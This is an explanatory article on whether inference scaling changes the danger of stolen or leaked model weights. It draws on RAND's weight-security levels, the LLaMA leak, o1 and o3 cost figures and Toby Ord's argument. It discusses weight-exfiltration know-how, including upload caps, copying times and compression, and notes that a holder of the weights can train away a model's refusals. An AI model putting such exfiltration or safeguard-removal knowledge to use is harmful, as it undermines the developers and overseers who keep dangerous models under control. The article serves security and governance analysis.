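# Whether inference scaling made stolen or leaked model weights more or less dangerous

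## Model weights and why they were guarded before reasoning models

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has billions of them, stored in a file that anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, both to protect an expensive product and because anyone who has the file can use the model without the developer's rules or supervision.

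Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, models began to gain ability by using more computation on each answer. Some people thought this made the theft of weights matter less, because a thief would still have to pay for that computation, while others thought it made theft matter more, because the same weights could now do more. Both groups were revising an older view, formed when running a stolen model seemed almost free.

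### Training compute and inference compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. To predict the next token, a computer runs the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions that use fixed numbers called weights. It then adds the predicted token to the text and starts again. During training, the developer's software compares such predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions, repeating this over an enormous body of text.

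"Compute" means computing power and the work it does. The developer uses training compute once, to produce the weights, and whoever runs the finished model uses inference compute each time it runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) reported that a single training run took far more compute than a single inference, but that most of the world's AI compute went to inference because popular services answer so many requests. The paper treated the inference compute that a deployed model needs as depending essentially on the model's size and design and the number of copies running. It left out how long the model works on a question, which was a reasonable simplification for the chatbots of the day because they began to answer at once.

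Inference scaling adds the missing term. It means raising a model's performance by spending more inference compute on the same weights, and there are two main ways to do it. One is longer reasoning: the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many thousands of tokens of them, before it gives an answer. A reasoning model, such as o1, is a model that its developer has trained to work like this. The other way is to make many attempts at the same problem and keep the best, whether by a vote among the answers or by some check, such as running a piece of code to see if it works. A user can combine the two, and the bill is then a simple product:

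cost of a task = price per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

The cost of running the same file of weights depends on how many tokens the model generates. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a typical estimate in 2024, a direct answer of 500 words (about 670 tokens) costs a third of a cent. With 50,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer, the cost rises to about 25 cents, and a thousand attempts of that length cost about $250.

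Developers run models during training to produce practice solutions and feedback from which the next version of the weights can learn. The developer pays for this inference once, and the benefit is stored in the weights. A thief gets that benefit without paying for it but, like the developer, must pay for inference at deployment each time the model works on a user's task.

### Theft, leak and open release

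Weights can leave a developer's exclusive control through theft, a leak or an open release. In a theft, an outside attacker or a disloyal employee takes a copy, which usually goes to one holder with good reason to keep quiet about it. In a leak, someone with access to the weights posts them publicly, and anyone can then download them. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose, and the result is called an open-weight model. The dispute over inference scaling concerns everyone who holds weights without permission. Here, "thief" means any such holder, including someone who only downloads a leaked file.

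Technically, the holder gains the same powers in each case. Most developers of leading models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), an online channel that carries questions in and answers out. The company can watch this traffic for abuse and cut off a customer. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI described such an arrangement in October 2023, in which it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft, and third parties used its most capable models through the API. Someone with a private copy faces no monitoring and can train the model further for any purpose, including to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

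Open and stolen weights differ in who has the file and how much help they can get. Businesses can lawfully host an open-weight model and rent it out, so a user needs no special hardware. Someone who steals a secret model has to find the computers alone, and may also have to work out parts of the model's design. In either case, the developer cannot get the file back. Sastry and colleagues argued for regulating chips because a trained model is an intangible good that people can share easily, while computing hardware is physical and comes from a small number of suppliers.

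### RAND's 2024 report

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives the fullest statement of the older view. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. They prioritised weights over training data, source code and anything else a developer might lose.

Their main reason was that the weights bring together everything costly about a model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the technical know-how. An attacker without the file has to assemble all of that. An attacker with the file needs only two more things. One is the model's architecture, meaning the structure into which the weights fit, and the structure of the weights may itself reveal that. The other is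 inference compute, which RAND estimated at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. (The report also gives this as $0.0065 per word, an evident slip for a thousand words.)

The second reason was practical, as RAND judged weights easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read its weights, so a company can put a restrictive interface between its staff and the file.

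RAND then counted 38 ways of attacking, in nine categories, and reported that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Defending against one category does not protect against the others. To give developers and governments a common measure, the report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should defeat. Nevo gave rough budgets for those attackers in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an August 2024 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. The last column below converts each budget into tokens at RAND's price.

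| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Effort behind one attack, as Nevo described it | Tokens the same money would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 200 million |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Perhaps one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 billion |
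| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal insiders | Often dozens of people, up to $1 million | 200 billion |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | 2 trillion |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | 200 trillion |

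RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. There is also little public evidence about such operations, because states rarely disclose them and victims may not notice them for years. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024, that nobody could yet defend a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and that the missing defences might take around five years to build.

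For the near term, the summary of RAND (2024) lists eight urgent priorities, most of which it thought a company could carry out within about a year:

- write a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights
- gather all copies onto a few monitored systems
- cut the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces through which staff and software use the model
- set up a programme against insider threats
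- build several layers of defence, in case one fails
- hire outside specialists to attack the system as a real adversary would
- adopt confidential computing, a hardware technique that shields data while a processor is working on it

No leading developer had fully implemented this list, according to RAND. Nevo's interview contains a calculation that explains the concern with headcount. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. (The sum treats the employees as independent of one another, and a doubt of 2% per person is an illustration, not a measurement.)

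All eight measures apply before a theft. RAND acknowledged that planning for the aftermath matters, but placed it outside the scope of the study. The report provided a scale of protection levels and a reason for using it, but RAND declined to say which models deserve which level and noted a lively debate over whether some need protection at all.

### The ratio behind the priority

The reason for using the scale was that training a model costs far more than running it, a point Nevo made more bluntly in the interview than the report did. A thief who obtains the weights avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and in practice more once talent and infrastructure are included. Running the model afterwards costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. "There's still some compute involved, but it's negligible", Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris. The architecture and the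 skill needed to set up the model were minor obstacles by comparison.

GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. At half a cent per thousand tokens, that would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens of use, or nearly 12 trillion words. Training the model therefore cost about 23 billion times as much as generating one 500-word answer.

Comparing these prices with the budgets in the table shows why the weights seemed like the thing to guard. No attacker below the top level could have paid to train GPT-4 from the budget for one operation, but all of them could have paid to run it. Even the amateur's $1,000 would have bought some 300,000 answers of 500 words. If nearly everyone can afford to run a dangerous model but almost no one can afford to train one, then almost everyone who might misuse it is stopped only by not having the weights, and money spent on preventing theft strengthens the one effective barrier.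 Low inference prices also mean that a defender gains little by hoping a thief will lack the computing power to run the model.

This argument rests on two assumptions, and in mid-2024 neither was controversial enough for Nevo or RAND to defend at length. The first is that the price per token roughly indicates what a task will cost. This is true when a task takes one attempt and a few hundred tokens. In the example of a thousand long attempts at $250 a task, the same $1,000 buys only four tasks, although the price per token has not changed. The second is that a thief would pay about as much as RAND's estimate, which was for inference in general. A thief with poor hardware, or too little of it, could pay much more.

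The second assumption is that tests at the time of release can settle what a stolen model is able to do. Luisa Rodriguez asked in the interview whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them. Nevo agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries, though even there a theft might bring an attacker years of advantage. It hardly matters for catastrophic misuse, which worried Nevo more. If tests establish that a model can help somebody develop a biological weapon, for example, the stolen copy can still do so after the developer has moved on to a better model. That answers Rodriguez's question well, but once performance depends on how much inference compute the user spends, a test settles what the model can do only up to the amount the testers spent.

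The argument persisted after reasoning models appeared. *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (80,000 Hours, March 2025), published six months after o1, included Nevo's explanation of why weights are so valuable to steal.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Until mid-2024, there was only one prominent case to test these claims against. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta did not publish the weights openly, but researchers could apply for them, and Meta said it would approve applications case by case. In early March, a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and copies spread across file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported at the time in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

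LLaMA was a strong model for its size. The technical paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the version with 13 billion weights outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large. Since the compute needed for each token grows with the size of the model, people who downloaded the file could match GPT-3's performance at a far lower running cost. According to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, the leak gave developers around the world their first full access to a model of that class.

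Reactions to the leak reflected an existing debate over open and closed research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because its model was still relatively closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that each widely distributed model was another gamble, because nobody knew the full range of what such models could do. Supporters of openness expected the leak to push developers to build safeguards (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). Meta defended its approach and said it would keep sharing its research.

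In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to ask what risk assessment had preceded LLaMA's release. They argued that a company can update a centralised model when it discovers abuse, whereas LLaMA would now always be available to people with bad intentions. They could point only to modest misuse. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn a chatbot built on it after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators' fears of fraud and cybercrime were predictions. Critics quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* thought the letter itself endangered open-source AI. The episode did not persuade Meta to keep its weights secret, and within months VentureBeat was reporting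 plans to make LLaMA available for commercial use.

It is debatable how much the leak proves, but it did confirm that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Nevo thought it also showed that safeguards added by further training do not survive when outsiders hold the file. He did not consider it a major security failure, because Meta had been giving the model to nearly anyone who asked and had meant to release it openly anyway. In a similar leak in early 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers posted a model called Miqu, and Mistral's chief executive responded by jokingly asking for attribution.

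Neither company had treated its weights as something to defend against determined attackers, and neither model was capable enough to make RAND's higher security levels seem necessary. LLaMA spread rapidly and the aftermath was mild, but this is weak evidence about how much harm the theft of a far more capable model would do, or whether the thief could afford to run it. In mid-2024, researchers had little evidence besides the price per token for judging whether a thief could afford that.

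## First reactions to o1 and o3, September 2024 to January 2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and published figures showing how much its results improved with more computation per answer. Two days later, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that o1 made published weights more dangerous than they looked. By January 2025, after OpenAI had shown o3, others were arguing that most thieves would not be able to afford to run such models.

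### One file, several scores

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the best American high-school students. In one, accuracy rises with the compute that OpenAI spent on training. In the other, it rises with the compute that the model uses during the exam. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute instead of adding a fixed amount. Over the range shown, the second chart roughly follows this rule:

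accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(inference compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time the compute grows tenfold. OpenAI put no numbers on the horizontal axis, so nobody outside the company could read b from the chart, but other figures in the announcement allow a rough guess. o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it made 64 attempts and took the most common answer. It reached 93% when a scoring function, which OpenAI had trained for the purpose, ranked 1,000 attempts. A thousand times as many attempts therefore bought 19 points, or about six points for each factor of ten. (This mixes two ways of choosing an answer, and someone who stole only o1's weights might not have the scoring function.)

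OpenAI also reported how voting affected GPT-4o, its earlier model without reasoning training, and o1-preview, the early version of o1 that it released on the day of the announcement.

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

With 64 times the compute, GPT-4o gained four points in mathematics. o1-preview gained 12 but still scored well below o1's result on a single attempt. Extra attempts helped much more with good weights, which suggests that inference compute makes stolen weights more valuable and is a poor substitute for them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the same vote raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. The mathematics results were therefore a poor guide to what more attempts would do in biology, the field behind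 Nevo's example of catastrophic misuse.

OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The model scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile, under the contestants' rules of ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, above the threshold for a gold medal. The weights were the same both times, so judging them by the first score alone would have understated what the model could do with more submissions.

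More thinking does not explain the whole jump. Even under contest rules, the system wrote many more candidate programs than it submitted. It chose 50 using the problem's public test cases, further tests that the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. According to OpenAI, 50 random picks would have scored only 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions the system did not need a way of choosing, because the contest's grader checked every program, so part of the improvement came from free use of a reliable grader. A thief has something similar for tasks where success is easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Where checking is slow or expensive, the thief still has to find the right answer among 10,000 candidates.

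The advantage of making so many submissions also did not last long. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's fuller account of the olympiad, reports that o3 later reached gold under the normal submission limit and without hand-made strategies for choosing what to submit.

A week after o1 was announced, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) wrote in its 19 September newsletter that it expected o1 to lead to large up-front investment in training together with "heavy continuous spending on inference". Someone who stole the weights would avoid only the training costs.

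### Weights that improve after release

The first people to connect o1 with the spread of weights were worried about open-weight models, which anyone can obtain without theft. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* (Nesov, 2024), published on 14 September, argued that existing open-weight models might be less harmless than they seemed. Llama-3-405B, a Meta model with roughly GPT-4's ability, did not appear capable of dangerous reasoning, but o1 showed that further training could teach a model of that class to reason usefully at length. AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, had shown that a system could gain ability from compute alone, without human examples. If the two approaches could be combined, people outside the leading companies might cheaply add long reasoning to weights they had already downloaded.

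Nesov was mainly concerned about timing. Meta's next model, Llama 4, might seem safe when Meta published it, and outside evaluators might agree because they would not give it o1-style training before testing it. A few months later, the method could be common knowledge, and the weights, which nobody could withdraw by then, could be the starting point for a much stronger model. Nesov allowed that o1 might be hard to reproduce if it had needed a great deal of human labelling, and that the training might still be too expensive for most people.

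This goes further than inference scaling, since the holder changes the weights instead of just running them for longer. It applies less to a model that its developer has already trained to reason, because there is less of this improvement left to unlock and a thief gets the reasoning ability at once.

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea added the point about running costs in a comment on Nesov's post. Cirstea wrote that the situation might be even worse, depending on how far inference scaling went. He imagined a Llama 4 with o1-style reasoning inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model work through a long task by itself. Anyone could run it for as long as they had the money or the compute, and could have it do machine-learning research to improve itself and its open-weight descendants. Cirstea thought that most actors probably lacked the compute to train a next-generation model from scratch,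 so the improvements would have to build on weights that somebody else had paid for. That makes the weights more important, because such a group could not produce them itself.

Before the end of September, people worried about AI risk were circulating Cirstea's comment along with a stronger claim, that if more compute and time were enough to raise performance, new algorithms might hardly matter any more, and the next open-weight models could let rogue actors cause a major incident. The claim about algorithms does not fit OpenAI's figures. GPT-4o gained only four points from 64 attempts, which shows how little compute could do for a model without the right training. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles on which o3 would soon be tested, took the same view in December: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The worry about misuse is sounder, provided whoever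 holds the weights has a model trained to reason or can train it to do so.

### The price of o3's best results

On 20 December 2024, the ARC Prize foundation published results that showed how much money and compute Cirstea's condition, "as long as they have the money/compute", could involve. The results were for a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but on which language models had done badly. GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024.

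o3 used the additional compute to make more attempts at each puzzle, not to reason longer on each attempt. It generated 33.5 million tokens in the cheaper run and 5.7 billion in the expensive one, but averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The expensive run used 57 million tokens per puzzle.

ARC Prize did not at first disclose the cost of the expensive run, saying only that it used about 172 times as much compute as the cheaper setting. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 on a separate set of 400 puzzles, or $16.70 per puzzle. Multiplying that by 172 gives about $2,900. The figure usually cited in the debate, $3,000 per task, rests on this kind of estimate.

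The estimate later changed twice. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, as a stand-in, which raised the estimate to possibly around $30,000 per task, as reported in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 ARC Prize recalculated with the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and got $4,560. All three estimates are of what a customer would pay, whereas a thief would pay for chips and electricity. At RAND's general estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, the same 57 million tokens would cost $285. The number of tokens is much better established than any of the prices.

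Most of o3's score was also cheap. At the December 2025 prices, the first run cost $2,680 for all 100 puzzles and the second cost $456,000. The second run solved about 12 more puzzles for the extra $453,000, or some $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. A thief with little money would still get 76 points without the last 12.

The philosopher Toby Ord thought that many people had misread the results. Forethought published his *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) on 21 January. In it, Ord wrote that a straight line on a log-x chart means costs must grow exponentially to keep progress constant, as they do when someone tries the same basic approach repeatedly. He guessed that o1 was doing better than that, but saw little in the published data to prove it. The comparison between o1 and o3 was also weak, because nobody had published results for the two at the same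 cost, and OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the public ARC-AGI training puzzles. It is therefore hard to tell how much of o3's lead came from better weights, which a thief would get for free, and how much came from spending more on inference.

### Easier to copy, harder to run

By January 2025 some people in AI safety had drawn a mixed assessment of weight theft from these facts, starting with model size. To reach a given level of performance, a developer can build a very large model that answers at once or a smaller one that thinks for longer. Understanding AI's *The latest AI models are hungry for inference compute*, written soon after o1 came out, reported that the cost of inference was already pushing companies towards smaller models. Smaller models have smaller files, which are easier to copy out of a data centre.

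One proposed defence against state hackers was an upload limit, a cap on how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The relevant sum is a division:

copying time = file size ÷ permitted upload rate

If the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a 2-terabyte file takes 200 days to leave and a 500-gigabyte file takes 50, so the defender has more time to notice the larger transfer. The claim about size is therefore correct when the cap is fixed.

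The likely reduction in file size is modest, however. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a later analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that training a model with a tenth of the compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to get the same performance. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training data together, so a tenth of the training compute implies a file about three times smaller. On these figures, a thief would finish copying the weights in a third of the time but need 25 times as much compute for every task. MIRI also found that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, so a developer cannot keep shrinking the model and making up the difference with longer reasoning.

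The permitted upload rate may change too. A developer has to set the cap high enough for customers to receive their answers, and a reasoning model sends out only a small part of what it generates. OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the raw text. If a model writes 50,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 670-token answer, only about one token in 76 is sent out, plus the summary. For the same number of busy chips, the developer could set a much lower cap, and copying the weights could take longer even though the file had become smaller. In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed by a factor of 16 to 100, far more than defenders had assumed. This affects copying time more than a threefold difference in model size does.

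In the mixed assessment, the high cost of using a stolen model was reassuring. A task at o3's highest setting cost $3,000, so the $1,000 that Nevo gave as the budget of an amateur attack would not pay for even one. The $10,000 of a professional hacker would pay for three, and the $1 million of a criminal syndicate or well-funded terrorist group for about 330. Such groups would struggle to get much work out of a stolen model. A state could afford more, but a rival with more chips could still get more out of the same weights.

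This led to the conclusion that fewer actors could exploit a stolen model at full strength. The number matters because of the unilateralist's curse. When many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, one with bad judgement or bad intentions is enough for it to happen, so the risk grows with the number of parties even if most are sensible. High costs reduce the risk by pricing most of them out. The argument holds only if dangerous tasks require the highest setting. If the cheaper setting is enough, at $17 to $27 per task, the amateur's $1,000 covers roughly 40 to 60 tasks and the number of capable actors hardly falls.

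The optimists themselves pointed out a further weakness, that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, $3,000 becomes $300 after one year and $3 after three. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, with a threefold gain from better algorithms and a 1.4-fold gain from cheaper computing, so the fall to $3 would take five years. On either estimate, cost protects a given set of weights for a few years at most, because a thief who cannot afford to run them today can keep them until running them becomes cheap. Ord nevertheless argued the following month, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, that stolen weights lose value.

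The policy analyst Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion about politics in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written soon after the o3 announcement. Inference scaling seemed good for preventing misuse in the short term, because only a few services had the computing clusters to run the best models, and those services had strong reasons to keep criminals out. Leicht worried that legislators might therefore write broad exemptions for open-weight models into laws meant to deal with risks several years away. By the time those laws mattered, costs would have fallen far enough for people to run dangerous models on their own. A company could make the same mistake with security if it protected its weights less carefully because the model was expensive to run, since it could not recover stolen weights when the model became cheap to run.

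### States that are short of chips

Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who co-wrote the 2024 paper on computing power and governance, was thinking mainly about China. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview released on 23 December 2024, three days after the o3 results, he explained why longer reasoning strains a country's supply of chips. If a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, its chips are unavailable to other users for ten times as long. The host, Jordan Schneider, concluded that this strengthened the case for American export controls on AI chips, and Heim agreed. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute could run only a tenth as many AI agents, even if its models were just as good. Heim expected better software to ease the strain over time, so that a task that once took 500 hours of chip time might later take 100.

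Asked about security, Heim nevertheless called the theft of weights "a shortcut". Training might need tens of thousands of chips, Heim said, but it produces a file of only a few gigabytes or terabytes, and whoever obtained that file could reduce or even bypass the need for chips. "Bypass" is too strong given Heim's earlier remarks about inference, because the thief saves only the chips used for training.

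That saving can be very valuable to a state with a limited supply of chips. Heim estimated that training current systems took around 20,000 chips. A state that has 20,000 and uses them all to train its own model can't run one until training ends. If it steals a finished model, it can use all 20,000 to run it immediately. The more chips a model needs for each answer, the more useful those freed chips become, so inference scaling can make theft more attractive to such a state even though it also increases the computing power needed to run the stolen model.

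A small criminal group gains nothing in this way, because it never had the chips to train a frontier model and so has none to free up by stealing one. Countries with very little computing capacity are in much the same position. Leicht, writing about governments that hoped to rely on imported open-weight models, thought access to a leading model would do little for a country without the data centres to run it.

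## February 2025: the argument that stolen weights lose value

On 13 February 2025, Forethought published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, in which Toby Ord argued that inference scaling could make model weights less worth securing. Some people in AI safety had pointed out in January that most thieves could not afford to run a model like o3 at its highest setting. Ord's argument also applies to thieves who can afford it, because it concerns the share of their total costs that stealing the weights would save.

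Ord started from news reports in late 2024 that leading companies had scaled pre-training well beyond GPT-4 and gained little. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and a shortage of good text was one possible reason for the poor results. In an interview recorded in May 2025, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he identified the disappointing model as GPT-4.5, which had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If scaling up pre-training no longer helped much, companies would put their growing supply of compute into inference, either at deployment or during training. Ord treated these as separate scenarios with different consequences, and his argument about theft applies only to inference at deployment.

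### The steps of the argument

Ord supposes that training compute levels off near GPT-4's while inference at deployment grows a hundredfold. Models still improve, but mainly because users pay for longer thinking. The argument then has five steps:

1. Training a leading model continues to cost about as much as training GPT-4.
2. A thief saves that cost and no other.
3. The cost of training a model of GPT-4's level falls about fourfold a year, because algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper.
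4. The thief still has to pay for inference, which now takes a hundred times as much compute per task.
5. Anyone who uses the model on the scale of today's leading services will spend much more on inference than the training cost.

RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, so a thief would at first save that much. The same theft would save about $20 million a year later and $1.2 million after three years, because by then anyone with the right skills could train an equally good model for that amount.

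Fourfold a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of training a model to a given performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a finding that the training compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither figure includes cheaper hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two effects gives a four- to sixfold fall in cost a year.

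Step 2 is more questionable. It equates the stolen file's value with what the thief would have paid to train a substitute, which makes sense for a rival company or a state with its own engineers and chips. But for a group that could not train such a model at any price, a fall in the training cost from $78 million to $20 million does not make the file less valuable. In a true plateau, however, even that group would soon have a legal alternative. Meta had already published Llama-3-405B, which had roughly GPT-4's ability but no training in long reasoning. Ord assumed that adding such training would cost comparatively little.

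### How much training a hundredfold increase in inference replaces

To compare the two kinds of compute, Ord used a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is two orders of magnitude. Multiplied by 0.7, that makes 1.4 effective orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25. A developer who spends 100 times as much on inference therefore gets roughly the performance that 25 times as much training compute would have given. A thief who has the same weights but cannot pay for the extra inference is behind by a factor of about 25 in effective training compute. Ord put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70-fold, so this thief would be about three-quarters of a generation behind, counted in orders of magnitude. A thief who could afford ten times the original inference would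 be behind by a factor of only five.

GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, so the alternative under this rule, a model with 25 times the training compute, would have cost nearly $2 billion at the same prices. A thief who stole that model would have saved the full amount. In Ord's scenario, a thief steals weights that cost $78 million to train and reaches the same performance by paying for more inference on each task.

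Ord took the rule from research suggesting that ten times the inference is often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pre-training. He did not explain why he chose 0.7, which puts the thief without money for inference 25 times behind. The thief would be 10 times behind at 0.5 and 100 times behind at 1.

One source was *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 small AlphaZero models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. These models choose a move by searching through possible continuations, and they play better when they search more. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search. Since 15 is 1.18 orders of magnitude, one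 order of magnitude of inference compute could replace about 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. On reflection, he thought the difference was that search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. His models were tiny compared with language models, and training them all took about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards. He left open whether the relationship would hold outside Hex. Each model's strength levelled off once its search was large enough.

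The other source was a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which compared several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates. The table converts the three estimates that best fit a user who runs an already trained model with more inference compute.

| Technique | Largest increase in inference that still helps | Training compute it replaces | Orders of training per order of inference |
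|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a tree of moves | 40-fold | 40-fold | 1.0 |
| Many attempts, answers expensive to check | 28-fold | 10-fold | 0.7 |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 0.5 |

These estimates cover the range that Ord quoted, but they also suggest that 25 is too high for a thief who only makes repeated attempts. If answers are hard to check, the benefit stops at 28 times the inference, so a hundredfold increase is equivalent to only ten times the training. If answers are easy to check, the benefit continues much further, but at the lower rate a hundredfold increase in inference is still equivalent to only ten times the training. Reaching 25 would take a better technique or a combination of several.

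The 2023 study had no estimate for long chains of thought, the technique behind o1. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the rule on recent models, including reasoning models, in an August 2026 analysis written for a fellowship at MIRI. The result was 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, which matches Ord's 0.7. It was based on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times their training compute reached with 111,300. Those token counts differ by a factor of 14, not the 25 that 1.4 orders of magnitude would require, so they imply a rate of about 0.86, almost the same as in Hex. Ruiloba Portilla also had to count tokens instead of compute, although a smaller model usually needs less compute to generate each token. The rule seems roughly right for this test, but the evidence is too imprecise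 to support a figure to one decimal place.

A bigger problem is that the rule adds training and inference as if they worked independently. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the model with more training gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. OpenAI had also found earlier that extra attempts helped o1-preview much more than GPT-4o. If good weights make inference more productive, someone with a large inference budget has more reason to steal them, and an additive rule leaves this out. Ord himself warned against relying too much on such formulas.

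### The share of the cost that theft saves

Ord wrote that running costs would be "the lion's share" of what a large-scale thief spends. He gave no formula for the thief's saving, but the following one puts his point in numbers:

share of total cost that theft saves = T / (T + N × c)

T is the cost of training, N is the number of tasks, and c is the inference cost per task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training costs $100 million and the thief runs 1.2 billion queries a year.

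| Cost per query | Inference for the year | Total without theft | Share saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $12 million | $112 million | 89% |
| $0.10 | $120 million | $220 million | 45% |
| $1.00 | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 8% |

If each query costs a cent, stealing the weights cuts the cost of a project from $112 million to $12 million, which many more organisations could afford. If each query costs a dollar, the total falls only from $1.3 billion to $1.2 billion, and very few organisations could afford the smaller sum but not the larger.

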